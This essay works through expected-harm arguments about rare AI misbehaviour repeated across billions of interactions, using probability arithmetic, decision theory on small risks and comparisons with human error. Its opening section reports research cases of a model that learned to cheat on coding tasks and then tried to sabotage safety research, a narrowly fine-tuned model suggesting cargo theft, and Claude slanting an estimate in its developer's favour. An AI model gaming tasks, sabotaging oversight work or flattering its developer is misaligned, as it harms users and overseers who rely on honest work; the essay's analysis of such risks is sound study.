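# Expected-harm arguments about rare AI misbehaviour repeated across billions of interactions

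## The argument and its arithmetic

An expected-harm argument about rare AI misbehaviour multiplies a very small probability by a very large number of uses. Suppose an AI system does something seriously harmful once in a million interactions. Hardly any users will ever see this happen, but it should happen about a thousand times over a billion interactions. If the argument is right, a rate of misbehaviour that no single user has reason to worry about can still be too high for a system that much of the world uses.

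Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, gave a short version of the argument in a mid-2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He supposed that a billion people use ChatGPT every month and that there is "a 1-in-1,000 chance of really misaligned behaviour". He said this would affect a lot of people and could do real harm, so even a very small degree of misalignment is very bad.

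The billion is realistic. About a month after the interview, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reported more than one billion active users, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. The one in a thousand is a supposition, and Evans did not say whether he meant per user, per message or per something else. If it is per user per month, a million people a month encounter the behaviour. If it is per message, the total depends on how many messages people send. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. At that pace, a billion people would send roughly 110 billion messages a month, and one in a thousand of those is 110 million. The two readings differ by a factor of about a hundred, so any rate needs a stated unit, whether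 that is a message, a session or a whole task handed to the system.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has three factual premises and a rule.

1. Each interaction with the system contains the harmful behaviour with probability p (the rate).
2. People use the system N times over the period in question (the exposure).
3. One occurrence does an amount of harm s, on average (the severity).
4. Whether the system is acceptable depends on whether the expected harm, N × p × s, stays below some limit.

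The argument is that if the rate and severity of misbehaviour are both above zero, the expected harm will exceed any fixed limit after enough interactions. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "rate", "severity" and "interactions" cover.

"Misaligned behaviour" here means conduct that goes against what the developers and the user wanted, and that comes from the model's own dispositions. Explaining bomb-making to someone who asks for it is misuse, and getting a date wrong is usually just a mistake, though the borders are not sharp. Evans described two examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The AI company Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, then ran it in a real codebase, where it tried to sabotage safety research. Evans's own team trained a model on recipes that were normal except that the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave sensible advice when asked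 how to make money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. Researchers set up both models' training to study how things go wrong, so these cases illustrate the behaviour but don't show how often it occurs in products. A milder example comes from a product, Anthropic's model Claude. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, describes in a written summary how Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

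An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending emails, whereas a plain chatbot returns a reply. Agents complicate the count of interactions because one delegated task can contain hundreds of steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of serious misbehaviour, a 500-step task has a chance of about one in 2,000. Agents are no longer a marginal use of AI. OpenAI reports that agentic work through its coding system Codex makes up 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, that its models produce each week for the company itself.

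In decision theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes together with their probabilities, which add up to one. Crossing a road is a lottery in this sense, and so is sending a message to a chatbot. A lottery ticket usually costs a little and very occasionally pays a lot. A *negative lottery* is the reverse, a choice that usually brings an ordinary benefit but carries a very small chance of serious harm each time someone makes it. On the argument's premises, every interaction with an AI system is a negative lottery, and there are billions of these interactions.

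The rule needs more care than the other premises, because multiplying by N proves less than it seems to. Suppose that each interaction also brings an ordinary benefit b. The expected benefit of the whole deployment, less the expected harm, is then

N × (b − p × s)

and N has no bearing on whether this is positive. At a rate of one in a million, the system does more good than harm on average as long as one serious failure is less bad than a million ordinary uses are good. That holds for ten interactions as much as for ten billion. So anyone who moves from "N is enormous" to "the system is unacceptable" needs a further reason. It could be a cap on total harm that applies whatever the benefits. It could be that harms compound, so that a thousand failures in the same week are worse than a thousand times one failure. Or the point may be a humbler one, about a mistake in reasoning: people round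 p × s down to zero when they think about a single use, and the large total shows them that they should not have. Evans's remark is compatible with all of these. His talk of "incredible reliability" sounds most like a cap, but he does not name one.

### How many failures, and whether there will be any

If one message in a million leads to a serious failure (p = 10⁻⁶), the expected number of failures in a billion messages (N = 10⁹) is N × p = 1,000. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's consumer plans averaged 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, or a billion about every nine hours. At the assumed rate, that traffic would have contained about 2,600 serious failures a day, while the average user, at 26 messages a week, would have met one about every 750 years. A user can therefore be right that they have never seen a failure, even when the developer is right to expect thousands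 a day.

Exposure also changes over time. Daily volume had grown almost sixfold from 451 million messages a year earlier. A developer who wanted no more failures per day in 2025 than in 2024 would have needed to cut the failure rate per message to about a sixth of its 2024 level. Such growth comes from both new and existing users, since people who signed up six months ago send roughly 50% more messages a day, according to OpenAI.

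When the rate of misbehaviour is high, there is no need to multiply it by the number of interactions. Evans calls a model that lies or sabotages research perhaps 5% of the time "completely unacceptable", and adds that the exact figure hardly matters for safety. The exact figure begins to matter when the rate is so low that neither a user nor an ordinary test would notice anything wrong.

The amount of harm is the number of failures multiplied by s, their average severity, which a single extreme failure can dominate. If 999 of the thousand failures cost someone $100 each and the remaining one costs $10 million, the average severity is about $10,100 and the expected harm is about $10.1 million, 99% of it from the single large failure. An estimate of s drawn from a few dozen typical cases would come out at $100 and miss nearly all of the harm. When severity varies this much, it is better to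 split the behaviour into kinds, give each its own rate and severity, and add up the products.

The expected number does not answer a different question that often gets mixed up with it: how likely is it that the harm happens at all? If p is the chance that one interaction goes wrong, 1 − p is the chance that it goes well. If the interactions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all N go well is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

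1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% over a thousand interactions and 63% over a million. A million interactions don't guarantee a failure because failures are not evenly spaced. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Over three million interactions, the chance of at least one rises to 95%. Over a billion, the chance of none is less than 10⁻⁴³⁰, which is practically zero.

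Which quantity matters depends on the harm. The expected number of incidents, N × p, is the natural measure for repairable harms that recur, such as corrupted files or bad advice. For an event so bad that a second one would add little, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one. As N grows, that chance levels off near 100%, while N × p rises without limit.

### Three lotteries with the same expected number

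The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that interactions are independent, but the formula for the expected number of failures does not. If each interaction is scored 1 when it contains the behaviour and 0 when it does not, the average score of one interaction is p, and the number of failures is the sum of the scores. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the scores depend on one another, so the expected number is N × p even if every failure is accompanied by a million others. Dependence does affect how far the actual number is likely to fall from the expected one.

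Here are three lotteries over a billion interactions. The standard deviation, in the last column, is the usual measure of spread.

| How the failures arise | Expected failures | Chance of no failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures: each interaction has its own one-in-a-million chance | 1,000 | practically zero | about 32 |
| Shared flaw: a 1-in-1,000 chance that the system has a flaw, which then causes a million failures | 1,000 | 99.9% | about 31,600 |
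| Total failure: a one-in-a-million chance that all billion interactions fail | 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000,000 |

The three cases look the same to a user, because in every row the chance that your next message goes wrong is one in a million. (With the shared flaw, this is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the flaw exists multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance that it affects your message.) They differ greatly for whoever is responsible for the whole system. Independent failures produce a steady toll, between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of deployments, which a company can measure, budget for and try to reduce. The shared flaw produces no failures in 999 deployments out of a thousand and a disaster in the other one. The track record is informative with independent failures but nearly useless with total failure, because one would expect a clean history of several hundred million interactions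 almost whatever the risk. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gives near-certainty of at least one failure in all three rows, but this is badly wrong in the lower two, where the true figures are 0.1% and 0.0001%.

Engineers call the pattern in those lower rows a common-cause failure: one flaw produces many failures, which therefore occur together. Insurers have long had to worry about losses that arrive together in this way. It takes surprisingly little of it to matter at the scale of a billion. If ρ is the correlation between any two interactions (0 when they are independent, 1 when they always fail together), the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

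N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is one in a million, which is far too small to notice by comparing pairs of conversations, the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 1,000, which is as large as the expected number. The shared flaw in the table corresponds to a correlation of only about one in a thousand.

Real AI systems probably resemble a mixture of these rows. All the users of a given model are talking to copies of one network, so they share any flaw in it, but a flawed model need not misbehave every time. In experiments that Evans described to 80,000 Hours, further training on a narrow set of bad examples made models misbehave much more broadly. When the researchers repeated the same training on the same data, some of the resulting models were more misaligned than others. This variation works like a shared flaw, because everyone who uses a model inherits the result of its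 training. A single model also varied when given the same question repeatedly, sometimes giving a misaligned answer and sometimes an aligned one, which is more like independent failures.

The model with the poisoned fish recipes adds a complication because its misbehaviour depended on the subject. Suppose a model misbehaves one time in ten when a certain subject comes up, that the subject comes up in one message in 100,000, and that the model never misbehaves otherwise. Its rate over all messages is again one in a million. But people whose work involves that subject face a one-in-ten risk each time they raise it, while almost everyone else faces none.

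### When the rate itself is uncertain

All of this has treated p as a known number, and nobody who releases a new model knows it. Suppose the available evidence leaves a 10% chance that p is 10⁻⁵ and a 90% chance that it is 10⁻⁸. The average is

0.1 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.009 × 10⁻⁶

which is almost exactly the one in a million used above. A billion interactions again give about a thousand expected failures, 1,009 to be precise. The worse case supplies 1,000 of these and the better case nine. Yet on neither hypothesis would anyone end up counting a thousand. The count would be around 10,000 or around ten.

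Even if the interactions are independent once p is fixed, they are also dependent for someone who does not know p, because one failure is evidence that the rate is the higher one and that more failures will follow. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one failure in the first million interactions from 63% to about 11%.

Expected harm, N × p × s, rises in proportion to p, so when p is uncertain the estimate should use its ordinary average. In the two-case example, the median is 10⁻⁸, which would give an estimate of ten failures. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and would give twenty. Both estimates leave out nearly everything that the 10% chance contributes. The online essay *Dissolving AI Risk* prompted a dispute on this point when it took the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts and arrived at a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control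 AI. A commenter objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across the different worlds we might be living in, and for expected harm the commenter is right. A typical value is useful for predicting the most likely outcome, which in the example is a system with about ten failures.

The ordinary average, however, depends almost entirely on the weight given to the worse case, which is usually the least well-supported number in the calculation. Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether that weight should be 10% or 1%, but lowering it from 10% to 1% cuts the expected number of failures from 1,009 to about 110. The dependence can be even stronger if whatever makes misbehaviour more frequent also makes it more severe. Multiplying the average rate by the average severity then gives too low a figure, so one has to work out the harm in each case before averaging.

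Evidence can change these weights a lot. A million test interactions without a failure would nearly rule out the worse hypothesis, which predicts ten, and would lower the expected number of failures over a billion interactions to about ten. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the two hypotheses were the right ones to consider. Developers have to extrapolate to estimate failure rates much lower than a test of this size can reveal directly, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a method for doing so.

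Someone can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion by disputing the rule or its inputs. The rule needs a limit that the arithmetic does not provide, and it is not obvious that a one-in-a-million chance of harm should count for exactly a millionth of that harm. Evans's rate of one in a thousand is a supposition, and a measured rate might be far lower, or higher. Severity ranges from a slanted estimate about an investment bubble to the sabotage of safety research, and a tenfold error in severity distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in p. Whether failures are independent does not change the expected harm. It matters a great deal, but only to people who think that a steady thousand failures should be judged differently from a small chance of a billion.

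## Decision theory on small chances taken many times

People routinely ignore small chances when making decisions. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith describes noticing a missing ingredient while cooking and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He would consider the time and effort, and whether the shop has what he needs, but he would not seriously consider the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way. Someone who sends a message to a chatbot ignores a one-in-a-million chance of serious misbehaviour in much the same way. That may be fine for one message, but it doesn't follow that a company handling a billion messages may do the same.

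Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues against ignoring small chances that recur often. He allows that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought. But if the engineers who design nuclear reactors ignored every chance of one in a million or less, each of a reactor's many components might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Parfit gives no number of components, but 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would run this risk 100,000 times a day, which would cause one catastrophe every ten days on average. This would happen even if the engineers estimated every chance correctly, because their rule would have them ignore all 100,000.

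Parfit writes that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we may affect a very large number of people, or when people will take the chance a very large number of times. In both cases the large number roughly cancels the smallness of the chance. His example of affecting many people is voting. He used an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state had about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the result would affect 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote is therefore twice what the better candidate's victory would be worth to an average American, which may well justify a trip to the polling station. AI misbehaviour is mostly like the reactors, because the chance is taken a billion times, even though each failure may harm only a few people.

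Designers, builders and inspectors already take trouble over steps that each barely change the odds of a building collapsing. Their combined care is why collapses are so rare, perhaps one per million structure-years or less (Lewis 2023, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*). A single sloppy inspection almost never brings a building down, but people still consider inspections worthwhile.

### Thresholds and the division problem

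In risk management, the practice that Parfit attacks is called *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a decision-maker treats a risk as zero.

Take a threshold of one in 100,000. A one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure in one message falls below it, so the user may ignore it. But a user who sends 3,000 messages a year, or about eight a day, faces a yearly chance of

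1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is 300 times the threshold. The system and the way the person uses it are the same in both calculations. All that differs is whether one cuts the year into 3,000 pieces. With a free choice of unit, almost any system can pass: if the rate per message is too high, one can quote the rate per word.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this division problem into a dilemma. They first argue that no single threshold can suit every context. A one-in-10,000 lifetime risk of death might seem negligible to a community of 100 people, but a risk of one in a trillion would not be negligible in a world of 10²⁰ people, where it would kill about 100 million. So the threshold has to depend on how many people bear the risk. But then the same risk can be negligible for every town but not for the country. If each town decides for itself,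 all of them may ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill somebody. If the decision is made for the whole population over time, someone has to add up all the risks, including those that nobody has created yet. A regulator who assesses a new chemical would have to anticipate the chemicals that will follow it. Ordinary decision-makers cannot do this, and sparing them such work was a large part of the threshold's appeal.

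The second half of the dilemma seems less serious for AI than for chemicals. A developer logs how many messages its models handle, so it can multiply the chance of harm per message by that number, though it will know less about its competitors' models or its own future ones. But once it has done the multiplication, the threshold no longer saves it any effort.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection, which applies even to a single decision. Suppose two kinds of playground paint are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit the playground is below the threshold, a rule that treats that chance as zero ranks the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is clearly the better choice, because it is never worse and might be better. Decision theorists call this principle statewise dominance. The same problem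 arises with two equally useful and equally cheap versions of a chatbot, one of which sabotages a user's work once in a billion messages. A company that followed the rule would have no reason to prefer the safer version, or to switch on a free safeguard.

Accepting a small risk can still be reasonable. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish *ignoring* a risk, or leaving it out of deliberation, from *accepting* it after weighing it up, as patients do when they take a medicine with known side effects. The user with a 0.3% yearly risk may be right to carry on. The division problem only rules out reaching that decision by treating each of the 3,000 individual risks as zero.

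### Better thresholds

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) examines more sophisticated rules that might keep the threshold and avoid these problems. Under the simplest, a person assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen, and calculates expected value from the rest. But if outcomes are described in enough detail, every one of them has a probability below the threshold. Treating outcomes as the same when the person values them equally mostly solves this, but the rule still fails in cases like the playground paint.

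More refined rules respect dominance but break another axiom, Independence. Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble that gives you X with some probability, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in place of X. People who break this axiom are open to a *money pump*, a combination of choices that leads to a sure loss. Kosonen discusses a way to avoid this exploitation, but concludes that the problems undermine probability discounting as a theory of rational choice.

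For AI, much depends on how low the threshold for ignoring small probabilities is. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and that Condorcet set it at one in 144,768. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for setting very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, but his threshold is about one in two quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times running. A one-in-a-million failure falls below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but its probability is two billion times Monton's threshold, so someone who fully accepts his view would still have to count it.

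Kosonen also describes a case in which discounters bring about the outcome they want to avoid. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, at a small cost. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody acts and the asteroid hits, although it would almost certainly have missed if enough of them had tried. A discounter can reply that the operators should consider their choices together, and should not discount if the group has a decent chance of making a difference. But then the discounter has to say who belongs to the group (Kosonen asks about small children, animals and aliens), and the right choice on Earth depends on what is happening in distant galaxies. An AI developer can avoid most of these problems, because its single decision to release a model leads to all billion interactions and it doesn't need to work out which other people's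 choices to include.

Kosonen points out that when the chances are considered together, it matters again whether they are independent. The three lotteries described earlier each have a thousand expected failures in a billion interactions, but they differ in the chance that any failure happens at all. When failures are independent, at least one is practically certain, and no threshold lets the developer ignore that. The shared flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, which is above every threshold just mentioned. With total failure, in which all billion interactions go wrong or none does, the combined chance is still one in a million, which Buffon and Condorcet would ignore and Monton would not. People who believe in thresholds and combine the chances properly therefore have little quarrel with the expected-harm argument about ordinary scattered failures, but they disagree with it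 about rare disasters in which everything fails at once.

### Failures that would need explaining

Smith offers probably the best defence of thresholds by defining them without probability. In his own example of the division problem, one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and the threshold is one in 15,000. Someone who wants to drill into a wall may then ignore the risk of each type considered separately, but not the overall risk of asbestos.

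Smith adds a case he calls a death lottery. Someone draws a ticket from a barrel, and if it is the one marked ticket, an innocent person dies. Smith thinks anyone considering this lottery has to take the death into account, however many blank tickets there are. Yet the same person might drive to the pharmacy to get medicine for a friend's headache without considering fatal accidents, even if the drive is more likely to kill someone.

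On Smith's account, the two differ because a death on the road would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver losing consciousness. Drawing the marked ticket would not, because some ticket had to come up. Smith therefore measures risk by abnormality, which is roughly how much explanation an outcome would need, and allows people to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough. Abnormality does not add up as probability does. Finding asbestos of either colour is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so how one divides the risk makes no difference.

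This solution looks too permissive when a risk is repeated a billion times. If one failure is abnormal enough to ignore, then at least one failure in a billion messages is at least as abnormal, so a developer could ignore something that is almost certain to happen. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise a similar objection. An outcome can be abnormal without being rare, they argue, so Smith's rule might permit someone to ignore a high probability of a death. They add that the abnormal cases are sometimes the worst ones. For example, extreme levels of the radioactive gas radon in a building are more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary levels.

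Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that whether a risk is abnormal depends on the evidence. A high radon reading needs no special explanation if you know only that levels are low on average, but it would need one if the materials had passed a thorough test. Smith also proposes breaking ties by ordinary expected utility, which deals with the playground paint. He claims only that people *may* ignore abnormal risks.

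This reply suggests that Smith's own test goes against the AI developer. A chatbot usually picks each word at random from a weighted set of options, so a rare harmful response can be very like the marked ticket. Like evidence about average radon levels, evidence that failures are rare does not make the next failure abnormal. Smith's defence works for the cook driving to the shops, but it does little for a company that knows only that it has had few failures. A developer that had found the cause of the failures, and had good reason to think that cause had been removed, would be in a better position.

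### What repetition justifies

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. His reasoning is understandable, since a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a one in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

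Samuelson thought this was a mistake and called it a fallacy of large numbers. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* sets out the reasoning. If the colleague dislikes a single bet, he should refuse the hundredth after taking 99. He should therefore also refuse the 99th after 98, and so on back to the first. The argument assumes that he would turn down a single bet however much he had already won or lost. That need not be true of everyone. Whelan's *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024) re-examines the claim for people who worry less about a given gamble as they get richer.

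The more general error is to think that repeating a gamble makes it less risky. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, gives the example of people who say an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships. One of his coin bets has a standard deviation of $150. Over a hundred bets, the standard deviation of the *average* result falls to $15, but that of the *total* rises to $1,500. Likewise, as an insurer adds ships, it knows its average loss per ship more precisely, but the total it might have to pay in a bad year grows.

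Using an AI that rarely fails is the same kind of gamble with the signs reversed, since it usually brings a small gain and, rarely, a large loss. When failures are independent, repetition makes their total predictable, but not smaller or more acceptable. It also doesn't turn a good bet into a bad one, unless the harms compound. Someone who would be right to send each message, whatever had happened before it, has no reason to object to a year of messages, because the 0.3% risk comes with 3,000 benefits.

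Repetition gives some support to multiplying probability by harm. Over many independent trials, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to its expected value, which is the traditional long-run argument for maximising expected utility. Kosonen objects that this depends on which gambles come up. If the prizes are so improbable that even all the bets together have almost no chance of winning one, the person who maximises is almost certain to end up worse off. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that when we see each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would want us to choose the highest expected value every time. Expected value seems right for scattered AI failures, because an expected total of a thousand failures is a forecast, and a company should no more round it to zero than a supermarket should round its expected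 losses from shoplifting to zero. The long-run argument is much less help with a total failure, which either happens or does not, so there is no average to approach the expected value.

### One reply or a policy for all of them

Parfit warns against the related mistake of considering only the effects of each single act. He argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Thinking about sets of acts is natural when the same model answers everybody. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its general-access Claude models, describes a hypothetical case in which many users send the same message. That passage concerns misuse by users, so the small chance is that the person asking intends harm.

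Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot how phishing emails get past spam filters, and that ten of them are planning a fraud. Each request has a one-in-10,000 chance of coming from a fraudster, and a policy of answering them all informs 99,990 people and helps ten criminals. If a reply brings an average benefit b, and a fraction q of the senders would use it to do harm h, the expected value of one reply is b − q × h. The policy's value is 100,000 times as much, so the two always have the same sign. Thinking about the policy mainly helps people avoid rounding q down to zero and treating each reply as harmless. It also lets them account for harms that grow faster than the number of offenders.

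Evidential decision theory gives another, more theoretical reason to think in policies. It holds that the best act is the one with the best expected results, given that you choose it. Kosonen explains that, since your choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, you should reason as if you were choosing for all of them. People are often only loosely similar, but copies of one model that receive the same message are about as similar as agents can be.

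Misaligned behaviour differs from misuse because the small chance of harm comes from the model itself rather than the user. A policy of refusing certain requests can stop a fraudster if the model follows it. Instructing a model never to sabotage anyone's work does not help if the rare failures are exactly the occasions when it departs from its instructions. The useful policy choices then belong to the developer, who decides whether to release the model, which tasks to allow and how closely to monitor it.

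### Whether a fatal mistake must eventually come

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said on the podcast The Great Simplification that controlling a superintelligent system would take a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion. It would have to work without a single mistake, no matter how advanced AI became or who attacked it. He does not believe complex software can meet this standard, and he wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence.

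If the yearly risk of a fatal mistake stays constant, one will almost certainly happen eventually, however small the risk. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 100 years without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 500 years it is less than 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

But the risk need not be constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they add up to only 2%. The chance of never having a fatal mistake is the product

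(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × …

which is about 98%, for ever. In general, as long as no single year's risk is 100% and the years are independent, the chance of lasting safety is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. They can fall without meeting this condition. If the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and a fatal mistake is certain in the end. Even so, the chance of having avoided one is 95% after a century and 87% after a million years. An eventual certainty can be too distant to matter to anyone.

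So a risk above zero does not make disaster certain. Whether the risk will fall quickly enough is a question about AI, and Yampolskiy has reason to doubt that it will, since he thinks systems become harder to predict as they become more capable. Growing use also raises the yearly risk. If use grows sixfold in a year, as ChatGPT's nearly did, the rate per message has to drop to a twelfth of its earlier level for the yearly risk to halve. Developers can learn only from incidents that people survive, so improvements have to come from lesser failures and from testing.

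Someone who is unsure which case applies can average the two. With even odds that the yearly risk stays at 1% or halves every year, the chance of getting through a century is about 67%, and the chance of lasting safety is 49%. Even if the risk is certain to halve every year, the 98% chance of permanent safety leaves a 2% chance of a fatal mistake, which is large if the mistake would end humanity. The falling-rate reply refutes the claim that disaster is inevitable, but Yampolskiy could give up that claim and still argue that the remaining risk justifies his ban.

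### Benefits, alternatives and human error

Outside such extreme cases, a decision requires weighing the expected harm against the benefits. Suppose that a billion interactions are worth $0.25 each to the people who have them, and that 1,000 of them cause serious harm. The benefits total $250 million, so the system breaks even if the average harm costs $250,000. This is the benefit of one interaction divided by its chance of causing serious harm, $0.25 ÷ 10⁻⁶. The system would also break even if one in forty of the harms cost $10 million and the rest cost nothing, since the average would be the same.

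The $0.25 should measure what people gain over the next best thing that they could have done. If an older chatbot or a search engine would have given them $0.20 of that value without causing any harm, the system adds only $0.05 per interaction, and the break-even severity drops to $50,000. The alternative may do harm of its own, however, and this counts in the new system's favour. Writing b₀, p₀ and s₀ for the benefit, failure rate and severity of the alternative, the quantity to look at is

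N × [(b − b₀) − (p × s − p₀ × s₀)]

An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per use can make the world safer if it replaces something that does equally serious harm once in 100,000 uses.

The alternative to an AI is often a person, so human failure rates are a relevant comparison. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argues from rough estimates that people are astonishingly good at avoiding catastrophe. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, or one per ten billion decisions if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients, or one per 60 million chances to make a fatal mistake if an operation contains 200 of them. A failure rate of one in a million looks poor by comparison.

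However, the numbers of decisions in these estimates are guesses. One commenter objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. If they make only one per mile, the estimated human error rate per decision is a hundred times higher for the same number of crashes. Comparing whole tasks, such as journeys or operations, is safer than comparing individual decisions.

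Accidents may also be the wrong comparison for misaligned behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that guns look very safe only if one leaves out suicides and homicides. In response, alyssavance said that intentional murder resembles misalignment, not error. On that view, pilots who deliberately crash are a better comparison than pilots who make mistakes. alyssavance cited eight such cases, some of them ambiguous, among about a billion commercial flights in fifty years, or roughly one in 125 million.

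Office work is closer to what most AI agents do. An employee who completes 20 tasks a day, or about 5,000 a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something seriously harmful in each, would do so once every 200 working years on average. Nearly one in five such employees would do so at least once in a forty-year career. That may be no worse than ordinary staff if the harm is passing on a confidential file, but few people would want to hire from a profession whose members sabotaged their employers' systems at that rate.

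Human reliability also depends heavily on the arrangements around people. Several commenters on the post cited surgical methods, road design and institutions that catch errors before they turn into disasters. The fair comparison is between a supervised employee and a monitored AI agent, including the failures that get past the checks in each case. Yampolskiy, who grants that nobody has ever managed to create a safe human either, thinks such checks work because people are roughly equal in power, so a group can control one person. He expects them to fail with a much more intelligent system. Present-day agents already differ from staff because copies of one model can fail together. If a company replaces a thousand clerks with copies that have the same average failure rate and severity, its expected harm is unchanged, but many of the copies are more likely than the clerks to start falsifying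 the accounts at the same time.

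## Whether multiplication gives rare events too much weight

Someone who hears that a chatbot will probably cause about a thousand serious failures may suspect that the calculation gives too much weight to a one-in-a-million chance. Psychologists have found that people often react to a remote danger as if it were far more likely than it is, and expected-harm arguments might be persuasive because of that tendency. The suspicion could also be about expected value itself. Even if someone never misjudges a probability, using expected value means that an outcome that will almost certainly never happen can determine their decision if it is big enough.

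### How people weigh small chances

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how much weight people give to a stated probability. They tested 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory, each in three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, and the student chose between it and each of seven sure amounts. The student then repeated the choice with more closely spaced amounts, to narrow down the sure loss that seemed as bad as the gamble. The students did this for 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, although the expected loss is $5. A 95% chance of losing $100, where the expected loss is $95, was equivalent to a sure loss of $84.

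In prospect theory, the account of choice that Tversky and Kahneman developed, people multiply the value of an outcome by a *decision weight* in place of its probability. The curve that they fitted for losses is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median estimate for losses was 0.69. At that value, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%, a 50% chance gets 45%, and a 99% chance gets a little under 95%. The estimate for gains was 0.61, so those weights differ slightly more from the probabilities. Overweighting small chances would help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

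The students received a flat $25 and never played the gambles, but this may not have affected their answers much. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. On average, those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

The data do not support extending the curve to a one-in-a-million chance of a loss, where it would give a weight about 72 times too high. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fitted well between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Even at 1% the answers were uneven. The median student equated a 1% chance of losing $200 (an expected loss of $2) with a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 (an expected loss of $4) with a sure loss of $14.

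In these experiments a computer told people the odds. Nobody tells chatbot users how often the chatbot will sabotage their work, so they have to go by what they have seen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared these two ways of learning about a risk. The researchers divided 100 students in Haifa into two groups and gave each student three of six problems, each a choice between two options. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other group saw a button for each option and could click the buttons as often as they liked to see random outcomes before choosing an option to play for real money.

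One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned from experience by clicking. Across the six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, though one was not statistically significant.

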